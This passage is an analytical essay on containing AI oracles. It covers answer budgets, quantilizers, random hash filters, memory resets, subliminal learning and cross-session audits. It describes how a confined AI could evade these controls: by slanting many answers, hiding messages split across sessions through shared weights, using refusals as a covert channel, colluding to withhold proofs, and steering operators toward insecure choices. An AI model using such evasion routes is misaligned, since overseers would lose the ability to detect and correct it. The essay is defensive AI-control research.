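A confined AI differs from a database in who might be the attacker. The health service trusts its own program and fears the researcher, and it knows ε because it adds the random errors itself. The operator of a confined AI fears the system that answers, which has no reason to make its own answers more random, so she needs some way to impose the limit from outside.

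### Staying close to a trusted reference

She could do this with a trusted reference, such as a weaker AI or a panel of experts whose answers she would accept. For each question, the reference assigns a probability to every allowed answer. The confined AI can propose different probabilities, but a simple program caps each answer's probability at e^ε times the reference's, then draws an answer at random using the resulting probabilities.

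After k answers, no sequence of answers is more than e^(kε) times as likely as it would have been with the reference alone. At ε = 0.01, this factor is about 2.7 after 100 answers and about 22,000 after 1,000. Suppose the reference has a one-in-a-million chance of leading readers into some disaster. With the AI, that chance is at most 2.7 in a million over 100 answers, but it could be as high as 2.2% over 1,000.

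These are worst cases, and most outcomes fall far short of them. Suppose the reference is evenly divided on every question and the AI raises the probability of "yes" to 50.5%, about as far as the limit allows. A run of 1,000 "yes" answers becomes about 21,000 times as likely but is still too improbable to worry about. The chance of at least 550 "yes" answers out of 1,000 rises only from 0.09% to 0.24%.

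The limit therefore restrains drift much better than you would expect from the exponential. On average, the AI adds five "yes" answers per thousand. Some drift remains, because this adds up to 5,000 over a million answers, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 500. The limit also does not cover any slant in the reference itself.

Under this limit, the AI can hardly help. If the reference gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, an AI that knows the answer can raise the chance of a correct reply only from 50% to 50.5%. To answer freely, it must be able to double the probability of one reply, which requires ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. A total budget of 10 therefore allows a thousand answers that barely differ from the reference's, or fourteen yes-or-no answers that the AI chooses freely.

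*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) describes the same trade-off for a system that returns what a good human would do. Such a system is very unlikely to take over the world, but equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because good humans rarely do either.

### Quantilizers

Jermyn was discussing the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top portion of a reference distribution. This distribution could be the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the top 10%. A system that always took the best-ranked action might find a bizarre strategy that scores well only because its designers forgot to rule it out. A quantilizer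 is much less likely to choose that strategy, since a human would almost never do so.

If a quantilizer chooses from a fraction q of actions, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. The expected cost of the choice, including costs the designers never thought of, is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's. This factor is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. MIRI reports that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same ceiling on cost, but that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

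How the bound extends to many answers depends on how they do harm. If every answer carries its own separate risk, the risks add, and a 0.1-quantilizer's total is still at most ten times the reference's. If harm depends on the whole sequence, the bound over T choices is

(1/q)ᵀ.

Suppose a disaster requires six particular answers in a row, and the reference gives each of them one time in ten. The reference would produce the disaster once in a million attempts. But if the quantilizer ranks the required answer in the top 10% at every step, it gives that answer every time and the disaster is certain, even though no step exceeds the tenfold limit.

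The operator could avoid this by applying the quantilizer once, to whole plans for answering all the questions. Any sequence of answers then becomes at most ten times as likely as before. But if that tenfold increase is spread evenly over a thousand answers, the system can raise each answer's probability by only about 0.2%.

### Fischer's random filter

Simon Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) proposes a way to use a system without a reference to compare it with. Fischer imagines an oracle that is very good at finding outputs that meet a stated objective, but that may choose among them to serve a hidden goal. He argues that outputs serving such a goal must be rare, since they have to satisfy the operator and also do something else difficult. If so, a random filter can remove nearly all of them while leaving some harmless ones.

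The operator can specify which outputs may pass without listing them. She picks a random hash function, which turns any output into a number within a fixed range, and accepts only outputs that produce one particular number. The oracle has to search for an output that both meets the objective and passes the filter, and the operator can check both conditions herself. Fischer took the idea from the proof-of-work puzzles that secure some cryptocurrencies.

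Suppose there are 10¹² satisfactory outputs, 10³ of them are dangerous, and the filter lets through one output in 10¹¹. On average, ten satisfactory outputs survive. The chance that a dangerous one survives is at most 10³/10¹¹ = 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. Even an all-powerful oracle cannot give a dangerous answer if none has passed the filter. Over a million questions, though, the chance that at least one dangerous output survives can reach about 1%.

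These numbers are not known for real problems. Fischer says it is unclear how strong to make the filter in practice, though he expects a wide margin for error because a plan to take over the world should be very hard to find. One commenter doubted that dangerous outputs would be rare for the most ambitious requests, because fulfilling those requests usually involves technology powerful enough to take over the world.

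The oracle might also refuse to answer, and the operator may then conclude that the filter is too strict and weaken it. If she weakens it until it passes one output in a thousand, she can expect one dangerous output to get through, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Fischer regards this as very dangerous. He suggests putting the question to different oracles and comparing the results, so that a dishonest oracle would have to predict what the others will find.

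Another commenter pointed out that an oracle that decides when to refuse sends one bit per question, and wondered whether it could conquer the world with a kilobyte sent this way. Fischer shared the concern and thought the total could be much more than a kilobyte if people asked many questions or kept weakening the filter.

Even without refusals, a choice among ten surviving outputs carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. Over a million questions, these choices carry more than 400 kilobytes. The 1% figure covers only the survival of an output that is dangerous on its own. It excludes anything the oracle might achieve through its million choices among outputs that are each harmless on their own.

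### The dispute over one bit

The writer Gwern objected in the comments that an oracle can do great damage even with very little choice over its answers. In his example, an oracle asked to cure cancer produces a long and sensible computing plan. The plan needs a database, and PostgreSQL and MongoDB would work equally well. Gwern says that MongoDB shipped with default passwords, which busy people forget to change. The operator forgets, strangers copy the oracle from the exposed database, and soon thousands of people are running it without any safeguards. To cause this deliberately, the oracle would only have to choose MongoDB every time, and it could defend the choice using only true reasons.

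Fischer replied that this is an ordinary security failure, which people can prevent by keeping the oracle's computer offline and running the plan on a different machine. He thought removing the superintelligent adversary would be a large gain, leaving only human attackers and accidents to guard against.

In a second reply, a commenter argued that Gwern had given the oracle far more than one bit. If two outputs survive the filter, the oracle chooses between two complete plans that the filter picked at random. Both may use the same database, so the oracle doesn't get to decide which database the plan uses. Another commenter agreed and added that measuring optimisation in bits is "a lot more subtle than it appears".

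How well this answers Gwern depends on how common the harmful feature is. If a fraction p of satisfactory outputs have the feature, and n of them survive at random, the oracle can choose an output with the feature whenever at least one survivor has it. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Share of satisfactory outputs with the feature | Two survivors | Ten survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 75% | 99.9% |
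| 1 in 10 | 19% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.001% |

The commenter is right that a plan with a rare feature, such as a cleverly hidden flaw, will almost never be among the survivors. But if half of all sensible plans use MongoDB, an oracle choosing from ten survivors can pick one that uses it almost every time.

Slant depends on features that are common among acceptable answers. For example, half of all acceptable answers might mention a drug's benefits before its side effects, and half might illustrate a point about investment with a mining company rather than a farm. Fischer's filter therefore protects well against a single specially built answer but poorly against a million answers slanted the same way.

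A stricter filter gives the oracle less freedom to slant its answers. If only one satisfactory output survives on average, the result is close to a random choice from all the satisfactory outputs, which Fischer compares to a quantilizer. But if the filter treats every output independently, about 37% of questions will have no acceptable answer, and an oracle could hide deliberate refusals among them. For another 26%, two or more outputs will survive, and the oracle can choose among them.

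Gwern's example also raises a problem that no filter of this kind can solve. If most satisfactory plans leave out the password change, a randomly chosen one probably will too. Fischer accepts this limit and says people should use the method only for goals where most satisfactory outputs are safe.

### Answers that leave no choice

A long answer does not always give the system much freedom. Suppose an operator has a 2,048-bit number, knows that it is the product of two primes, and asks for the smaller one. The answer may be more than a thousand bits long. But only one answer is correct, and she can check it by division, so the system can choose only whether to give it.

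This suggests measuring how much of the budget an answer uses by how much choice the AI had, instead of by the answer's length. If n possible answers would pass the operator's check, the answer uses log₂ n bits. If only one would pass, it uses none, provided that the operator never sees the ones that fail. If the check is weak, as when the operator asks for readable advice about a career, the answer uses nearly as many bits as its full length.

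When an answer is split between oracles, Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule of verifying each part before asking for the next keeps this charge low. Suppose a warehouse has 32 aisles with 32 compartments each, and one of the 1,024 compartments holds a faulty component. One oracle names the aisle. A machine scans that aisle for the fault, and the operator then gives the oracle its reward and shuts it down. Another oracle names the compartment, which is also scanned. The operator has received ten bits, but at each stage only one of the 32 possible messages could pass the scan. If three aisles contained faulty components, the first oracle could choose among them, and the charge would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

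The scan should come before anyone reads the answer. Otherwise, an oracle willing to lose its reward could send any of the 31 wrong messages, and the operator would read it.

Few important questions can be split into parts that can be tested separately. For example, no one can test half of a recommendation about which research project to fund. Verification also takes time. If each answer is a forecast for the coming week and each question depends on the previous result, ten answers take ten weeks to verify.

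When a question has many correct answers, the operator can ask for the canonical one, meaning the one that a fixed rule picks out. A theorem usually has many proofs, and a hostile system could choose one that also contains a hidden message. In Christiano's scheme, the operator therefore asks for the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short.

Christiano presents the AI as a hostile genie in a bottle. The genie sends its proof to a filter, which checks it and tells the operator only whether a valid proof arrived. The operator puts each question to a new genie, which she frees if it supplies a proof and destroys if it doesn't. She asks for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until a genie succeeds. She then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0, or with 1 if that fails, and works out the rest one bit at a time.

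This method takes about two questions per bit of the proof. Christiano also describes a faster method, which would find a proof a trillion bits long in about 80 questions. The operator uses about 40 to find the proof's length by repeated halving, which is enough because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. The operator uses the other 40 to find how many random constraints to add before only one proof satisfies them all. The filter can then let the whole proof through, since the genie has only one message that will pass. Although this answer is very long, Christiano wrote that the genie had "exactly zero influence" over which solution the operator received.

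Christiano later withdrew the claim, adding a note to the post that says, "This scheme doesn't work at all." The filter can check a "yes", which must come with a valid proof, but nothing confirms a "no". Suppose there is a harmless proof 900 bits long and another of 950 bits that contains a dangerous message. If every genie that could give a shorter proof withholds it, the operator will accept the dangerous one as the shortest. Each genie that does so is destroyed for the benefit of the rest. Christiano had argued that no genie would make this sacrifice if it cared more about its own fate than about anything that happened later. Commenters replied that very intelligent systems in the same position might in effect make a single joint decision.

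The scheme fails because the operator has to trust the genies' claim that no shorter proof exists. One commenter suggested asking them to prove that claim, but Christiano thought that a system clever enough to prove the theorem might still be unable to prove that it had found the shortest proof. This problem doesn't arise with the prime factor, because simple arithmetic guarantees that there is only one correct answer.

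The idea is still useful in a weaker form. An operator who asks for probabilities can require the system to round them to the nearest 10%. This leaves 11 possible answers instead of the 101 available with whole percentages, and lowers the most an answer can count against the budget from 6.7 bits to 3.5. She can also specify the order in which a report presents its findings. Both rules still leave the system some choices, but they remove ones she didn't need it to make.

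### Who sets the budget, and for whom

Fischer and Christiano both write as though one careful person were asking all the questions. If fifty operators each have a budget of a thousand answers, the system can give 50,000 without any operator exceeding her limit. Separate budgets fail in the same way for databases, because two researchers can combine what they learn. A privacy budget therefore has to cover everyone who might pool their answers. Hardt and Ullman describe data science competitions, in which hundreds of people repeatedly test their methods on the same data, as an extreme case of this kind of questioning.

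By the same reasoning, the budget for a confined AI should apply to the system as a whole, including all its copies, since copies of one trained network are likely to share any slant. Someone would have to keep a shared record of the answers and have the power to refuse new questions. The developer is best placed to do this, but a developer who sells answers loses money by enforcing a low limit. An outside body would not have that conflict, but it would need access to every operator's records, and operators may have good reasons to keep their questions confidential.

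A single total is also a crude measure, because it counts a thousand answers on unrelated subjects the same as a thousand that all bear on one decision. A separate budget for each major decision would avoid this, but someone would have to judge which answers bear on which decision. That can be hard, because a system could influence an election through answers about crime, prices and hospitals that never mention voting.

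The renewal period also matters, because resetting the budget every month treats last month's influence as gone. The one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that much of it remains.

The earlier model of drift offers one guide to the size of the budget. If 51% of answers push one way and 49% the other, the slant has as much effect as chance after 2,500 answers and more after that, so a budget of 2,500 would keep the slant from outweighing chance. If the split is 60 to 40, the slant matches chance after only 25 answers. The operator does not know how strong the slant is, and even a budget of 25 is too large to stop a harmful message split between two answers.

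A budget of 2,500 yes/no answers a year allows about seven a day and totals 313 bytes. That might be enough for a laboratory that uses a confined AI to find proofs or locate faults, especially if it did not count answers whose correctness it could fully check. A company that answers questions from the public could use up the year's budget in the first minute.

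## Memory wiping and separation between sessions

A query budget limits how many answers a system gives, and a reset limits what the system can carry from one answer to the next. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) credit the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea of resetting an oracle after every answer. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), Sarma and Hay list the reset among the proposed controls for oracles and say that it would prevent long-term social engineering, in which a system manipulates its users through a series of answers.

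Resetting an oracle between sessions blocks plans that depend on remembering earlier answers. Suppose the oracle wants a company's board to approve a project. If it keeps its memory, it can try one argument in March and another in April, see which the board preferred, and build on that one in May. If the operator resets it after each session, it won't know in May what the board has heard or how the board reacted.

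The reset also removes one reason to seek resources. An oracle that has answered a hard question may still want to improve its answer, for example by getting more computing power to check it. After a reset, it doesn't know it gave the answer, so it has nothing to improve.

However, a reset erases the system's knowledge of the past without stopping it from caring about the future. Episodic reward is meant to do that. In the earlier example, the stock-picking oracle gave a slightly worse first answer to get easier questions later. An oracle that knows it will lose its memory would do the same if it cared about the rewards of whatever system came next. Its successors would not need to know what it had done. The 2012 paper therefore calls the reset useless against a system that values any similar successor.

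Readers also remember an oracle's earlier answers. Someone who has seen it give 98 correct answers will trust the ninety-ninth, even if the oracle has no record of the others.

### The same weights in every session

A neural network's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it answers. A reset does not change them, so every session starts with the same habits. If a model tends to mention a drug's benefits before its side effects, it will do so as much in 10,000 separate sessions as in one long one. The earlier estimate of drift, eN, is the same in both cases. A reset can even preserve a slant, because an operator who points out the habit may get the model to drop it for the rest of the session, but the reset erases that correction.

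Shared weights can also replace memory when a system splits a message between answers. In the earlier example, the first answer was a coin toss, H, and the second showed whether H matched the secret bit, Q. A reset seems to prevent this, because the second session has no record of H.

But two copies of one network can agree on H without a coin, by using the same fixed rule to work it out from something that appears in both questions, such as the name of a project. H still looks random to anyone who does not know the rule. The first copy answers H, the second compares H with Q, and a reader who has both answers can recover the message.

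This worst case requires a system that tries to pass on a hidden message and a reader who puts the two answers together. An operator can make the message harder to pass on by replacing names and dates with random labels, so two questions have less in common.

### Past answers in new questions

After a reset, an answer can depend on the question and on chance, but not directly on earlier answers. The operator, however, has read those answers. Let f be the system, leaving chance aside, and let g be the way she chooses her next question. Then

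aₜ = f(qₜ) and qₜ = g(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

If the questioner's next question depends on the AI's earlier answers, the new answer can depend on them too. She can prevent this by choosing all her questions in advance, or by having someone who hasn't seen the answers write them.

Wiping a system's memory between sessions does not stop it from steering an investigation by making one line of inquiry sound more inviting at each step. It can do this without memory as long as each question reveals which choice the operator faces, and a question that left this out would rarely get a useful answer.

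Operators often include information from earlier sessions in a question more directly, by pasting in an earlier report or attaching notes that summarise it. Tight limits on each answer make this easier, because the complete record of a thousand yes/no answers takes up no more room than a sentence or two.

Past answers can also reach later sessions through a database. Suppose a company stores an oracle's reports in the same files that the oracle searches when it answers. In one session, the oracle finds a piece of evidence that moves even odds on some claim to 3 to 1, and it writes a report. In a later session, it finds both the evidence and the report, treats them as two independent reasons, and arrives at 3 × 3, or 9 to 1. If it combines the evidence with this latest report in another session, it reaches 27 to 1. The odds keep rising even though the oracle has found no new evidence about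 the claim and has no memory of earlier sessions.

The company could keep the oracle from learning about its earlier answers by keeping its reports out of company files, or by letting it search only documents written before its first session. The second rule is safer, because employees will repeat the oracle's conclusions in their own memos. But then the oracle cannot answer questions about anything recent. If a question is about today's share prices, those prices may reflect what investors did after reading earlier answers.

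### Answers as training data

Past answers can also reach later models through their training data. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Text collected from the web also contains a growing share of model-written text, so a model's answers may help train its successors without anybody planning it.

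The simplest effect is imitation. If a successor learns from a million answers that put benefits before side effects, it will probably do the same. A developer who noticed the pattern could correct it by editing the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, which editing may not remove.

The experiments start with two copies of one model. The researchers give one copy, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, and then ask it for unrelated output, such as more numbers for a random list. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train the other copy, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl more often than a control model trained on numbers from a copy without the trait. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency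 to misbehave.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment and confirmed the effect. They trained each student on 10,000 of its teacher's answers. In their most striking example, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers to a question about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control.

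The effect varied widely. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after learning from teachers that favored those animals. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but more weakly than numbers did. Another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

Van der Weijden and colleagues found that limiting a teacher to one-digit numbers, rather than allowing three digits, usually made the preference it passed on stronger. They had expected the opposite, since the teacher had less room to encode anything. This was one model and one task, but it suggests that making a low-bandwidth oracle pick its answers from a short list does not protect against this effect. The numbers also gave almost no outward sign of the preference. A simple statistical classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing the numbers of a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, where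 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A confined AI that answers in ordinary language would produce data more like those in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026). The teacher's preference passed to the student through faithful paraphrases, even when the text expressed the opposite view. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight new tasks it tested. It also proposes a method that can detect and block the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

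Vo and colleagues tested how long a trait lasts. They gave three copies of Qwen2.5-7B a preference for owls and had each write number sequences. A fresh copy of the original model learned from those numbers and wrote sequences of its own, which trained another fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. Every generation started from the same original model, so only the numbers passed from one to the next.

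When the researchers asked these models to choose an animal, the three initial copies mentioned owls every time. The first generation mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three starting copies for producing an unusually large share of usable number sequences. A test can also miss the trait. When the researchers removed the standard instructions that Qwen receives before each conversation, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on all 20 test questions.

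### How far subliminal learning reaches

Other studies suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The effect was strongest when the correction was of moderate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's instructions. In one case, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the instructions used in its training, but only 12.9% of the time with no instructions.

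*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training, and offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. Training on the teacher's numbers then shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference for owls.

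This also explains why the effect usually fails between different models, which represent the same idea by different directions. Shifting Qwen in its own direction helped it predict numbers written by a Qwen teacher, but shifting another model, OLMo, in its own direction made it worse at predicting the same numbers. Ordinary language may be less restricted than numbers, since Vo and colleagues cite one study in which it carried a trait between models of different designs.

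In most of these experiments, the student learned only from its teacher's output. A confined AI's published answers would be a tiny part of the data for a large new model, and Vo and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a trait survives when the teacher's output is mixed with other data in this way. The results are more worrying for a developer who makes each new version by fine-tuning the same base model on last year's transcripts. She could remove that risk by keeping the transcripts out of the training data.

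### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

A plan that spans many sessions requires different copies of a system to work together, and researchers disagree about whether capable systems would. Eric Drexler thinks designers can prevent this cooperation. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he suggests getting trustworthy answers from oracles that nobody trusts individually by having some propose answers and others look for faults in them. The usual objection is that the oracles would collude to deceive their users.

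Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions that designers control. The table lists his six conditions and shows how each applies to a single model that operators reset after every answer.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | One model, reset after each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few systems | Many systems | Many sessions of one system |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins the plan | Depends on the plan |
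| Diversity | Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Identical copies |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels | Limited, if old answers stay out of new questions |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible | Single |
| Shared knowledge | All know these circumstances | They lack strategic knowledge in common | Same training, no news of other sessions |

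He argues that designers have practical reasons to choose the harder conditions anyway. Competing proposals and independent critics improve the quality of answers. Applying a fixed model to a series of problems gives more stable results and produces what he calls "history-blind, single-move decisions", as does a reset.

Adding critics helps only if they differ. Suppose twenty critics examine a deceptive answer, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If they are copies of one model that always decide alike, that chance is 80%.

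In an online discussion of the argument, Yudkowsky objected that it was arrogant to expect people to be able to make twenty much smarter systems betray one another if all of them would do better by cooperating. He argued that the systems would not need similar aims, because each could imagine the range of systems it might be dealing with and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to cooperate in return.

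Drexler replied that he had claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing one that fails does not refute him. He said critics would need something close to a theorem to dismiss the whole approach. He also rejected the picture of twenty minds with their own plans. Language models, for example, learn to predict text, and he thinks they can be very capable without having goals.

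Yudkowsky conceded that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but he doubted that they could do enough to protect people from the stronger ones that would follow. He also thought it safer to build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem than several that watch each other for deception, because systems that watch for deception have to reason about minds and deceit. Drexler answered that limited systems could still excel at engineering design and testing defences, which would let people prepare before stronger systems arrived.

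Another participant raised the problem that copies of one system may have no reason to betray each other. Nobody knows how to build a system that treats its own copy as a stranger. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so even different ones share a great deal of knowledge.

Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling, because they give the same answer to the same question, even a deceptive one, and may support each other's deceptions when the questions differ. He said that for some purposes designers must count any number of copies as a single source of information. But he thought some limits would work even on copies. If they cannot communicate, they cannot coordinate a plan that depends on new information, and without a shared clock they cannot time their actions together. An operator can also repeatedly return a copy to a saved state and test it with different questions,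 which makes deception risky for the copy.

### One model in every session

A reset therefore gives an operator Drexler's single-move decisions, and careful handling of questions gives her limited communication. Neither gives her diversity, without which running more sessions helps very little. Limits on communication can also fail in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages.

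The effect of a defector depends on what the copies are doing. A message split between two answers fails if either copy refuses to take part, but a slant across 10,000 answers is much harder to disrupt. In the earlier example of the vote, the answers added 100 votes to one side's expected total. If one session in ten had given an even-handed answer instead, the rest would still have added 90.

A shared slant also does not require collusion. The same weights produce the same slant in every copy, whether or not the copies model one another, want the same result or have goals at all. Even if Drexler is right about collusion, 10,000 sessions of one model could still push their readers the same way.

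Using different models would help more. Suppose an operator divides N answers equally among m models, whose slants are equally strong but point in independent directions. Each model contributes a total of eN/m, and the contributions partly cancel, so the typical overall effect is

(eN/m) × √m = eN/√m.

With 25 models, the typical effect on the vote falls from 100 to 20. Any slant the models share will not cancel out, and they are likely to share one if they learned from similar text. For example, the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested all leaned towards richer countries, so dividing bare questions among them would not have removed that lean.

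### The costs of forgetting

A reset erases useful knowledge along with anything dangerous. If an operator asks forty questions about a 200-page project file and resets the system after each one, the system has to process 8,000 pages instead of 200. A computer can do that quickly, but the operator must also explain again what she has already tried, which sources she distrusts and what she meant by her last question. If she leaves something out, the system may repeat a mistake that she corrected the day before.

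She can restore much of this context, but some of it comes from the system's earlier answers, which the reset was meant to keep out. Original documents are safer to include than the system's summaries of them. Results she has checked are safer still, especially if only one answer could have passed the check. For example, a mathematician can carry a proved lemma from one session to the next and leave out the system's remarks about which lemma to try next.

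Some tasks are harder to divide. An investigation may depend on hundreds of small judgements that nobody can verify separately, so an operator may have to let the system remember them until the work is finished. She could then reset it after each project instead of after each answer. This keeps one project's history out of the next, but it gives the system longer to learn what persuades her. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the potential to distort a user's beliefs usually grew as a conversation continued, which is some evidence in favour of shorter sessions.

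Commercial developers are moving away from wiping memory between sessions. Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, and a personalised companion of the kind Suleyman promises would have to know its user. People prefer not to repeat themselves, so an assistant wiped after every answer would be less convenient than its competitors. A laboratory that asks a confined AI separate technical questions would lose much less by wiping its memory.

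A compromise is to reset the system but let each user keep a page of notes for the next session. Before that session, she can read the notes to see what the system will know about her, and edit or delete anything she does not want it to use. But she may not recognise a slanted conclusion from an earlier answer, and if she leaves it in her notes, the next session will start from it.

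## Auditing answers across sessions

A reset stops a system from carrying its earlier answers into a new session, but the operator can still keep a record of them. A cross-session audit searches that record for a slant too faint to show in a few answers.

### How many answers an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor sorts answers by which of two options each one favours, and expects an even-handed system to favour each option half the time. Let d be the amount by which the system's true rate of favouring its preferred option exceeds a half. With n answers, chance typically moves the observed share by about 0.5/√n. This error shrinks as she adds answers, but d stays the same.

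She might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real slant. For that, d has to be about 2.8 times the typical error, so

n = (2.8 × 0.5 / d)² = (1.4 / d)².

If the system favours one option 51% of the time, an auditor needs 19,600 answers to detect the slant reliably. If the share is 50.1%, she needs about two million. An operator with only forty answers could reliably detect a slant only if the share were about 72% or higher. A thousand operators who pooled forty answers each could detect a share of 50.7%.

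In the earlier voting example, each answer moved one reader's chance of voting for an option by one percentage point. The table shows how many votes a slant of each strength would be expected to gain by the time an auditor had enough answers to detect it.

| Share of answers favouring one option | Answers needed | Votes gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 0.4 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 4 |
| 50.1% | 1.96 million | 39 |
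| 50.01% | 196 million | 392 |

A weaker slant gains more votes before anyone can detect it, but it has to reach far more voters. A gain of 392 votes could reverse a defeat by fewer than 784, an extremely close result among 196 million people. In this example, an auditor who had every answer could therefore detect almost any slant that was likely to matter, as long as she sorted the answers correctly and finished before the vote.

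A slant that appears on only one topic in a hundred is harder to find. A random sample has to be a hundred times as large, or 1.96 million answers, to include 19,600 on that topic. The auditor also has to count the topic separately, because a one-point slant on it moves the total for all answers by only a hundredth of a point, which would take 196 million answers to detect.

But if she tests a hundred topics separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, she should expect about five false alarms even when the system has no slant. To keep the risk of even one false alarm near 5%, she needs stronger evidence on each topic, which raises the number of answers per topic from 19,600 to about 47,000.

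Sorting mistakes increase the number of answers an auditor needs. If graders put one answer in ten on the wrong side at random, a one-point slant looks like 0.8 points, and the auditor needs about 30,600 answers to detect it. If graders instead tend to see balanced answers as favouring the second option, grading more answers does not reduce the error. Counts of this kind also cannot reveal information encoded so that the answers' statistics look normal.

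### Checking a random thousand

An audit can also check whether answers are true. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, suggests asking an oracle only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. Exhaustively testing perhaps a thousand of the oracle's answers would then give a "pretty good estimate of its trustworthiness", however many questions it had answered.

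The auditors must choose the sample at random after the oracle has answered. If the oracle could predict which questions they would test, it might answer those honestly and lie on the rest. The paper rejects special test questions for the same reason. It also expresses doubt about "honey-pots", forbidden resources that the operators leave within reach to see whether the oracle takes them. These may be useful early in development, but a very intelligent system would recognise such an obvious trap.

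If a fraction p of all answers are false, the chance that auditors find no errors in a thousand randomly chosen answers is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.3%. So if they find none, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.3%. The paper is right that this limit does not depend on the total number of questions, but the number of false answers it allows grows with that total, from 3,000 in a million answers to three million in a billion.

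Random checks deter frequent lying but do little to deter rare lying. If experts check a thousand of an oracle's million answers, they have a 63% chance of catching it if it lied a thousand times, but only a 1% chance if it lied ten times. If each answer takes an expert a day to verify, those thousand checks take about four years of work. People may also want an oracle mainly for questions they cannot answer themselves, which this method excludes.

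Even if all thousand answers are true, they may share a slant. An oracle that always describes a drug's benefits before its side effects would pass every check for truth. The auditors could look for slant in the same sample by recording which side each answer favours, but with a thousand answers they would reliably detect only a slant of about 4.4 percentage points or more.

To find omissions, auditors would have to decide what else a good answer should have included, which takes more judgement than checking a fact. They should also sample refusals. Because they can answer the questions themselves, they can check whether a reply of "undetermined" was justified and whether the oracle refused more often when the truth would have hurt one side. This would expose the selectively silent oracle described earlier, which withheld four unfavourable findings about a medicine.

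### Comparing different systems

The same paper proposes another check. This one doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The operator asks the same question of several oracles that differ in design and cannot communicate. A lie succeeds only if all of them tell the same one. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so an oracle that needs to match the others has a reason to tell the truth. This makes the truth a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

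If a question has a thousand equally tempting wrong answers, two oracles that each pick one at random will match once in a thousand attempts, and three will match once in a million. But a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so any two oracles that lie will agree. Comparing oracles' answers is therefore less useful under the tightest per-answer limits, which allow only a yes or no. It also fails if one lie stands out, such as the answer most likely to persuade people to give AI systems more freedom, or if the operator cannot maintain Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion.

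Where several answers are acceptable, comparing two oracles' answers to a single question doesn't reveal a slant, because honest oracles might recommend different databases and slanted ones might recommend the same database. The auditor has to compare how often each one recommends a given database across many answers. To detect a difference of one percentage point, she needs about 39,200 answers from each oracle. A difference shows that at least one of them is slanted, but not which one, and similar rates may mean that both are slanted the same way.

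The operator also has to decide what to do when oracles disagree. Discarding every disputed answer gives each oracle a veto, even though it seems cautious. In the earlier example, five findings about a medicine were favourable and five were unfavourable. Suppose an honest oracle reports all ten correctly, while a dishonest one misreports four of the unfavourable findings. The operator discards those four and keeps five favourable findings and one unfavourable one. As before, a reader who started at even odds ends at about 5 to 1 that the medicine works.

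Every finding the reader saw was true, and two oracles had confirmed it. The dishonest oracle produced the slant entirely through answers that nobody used. If the operator investigated disagreements instead of discarding the answers, she would discover that the same oracle had been wrong all four times. If she could investigate only some of them, she could still record which side each discarded answer would have helped and look for a pattern.

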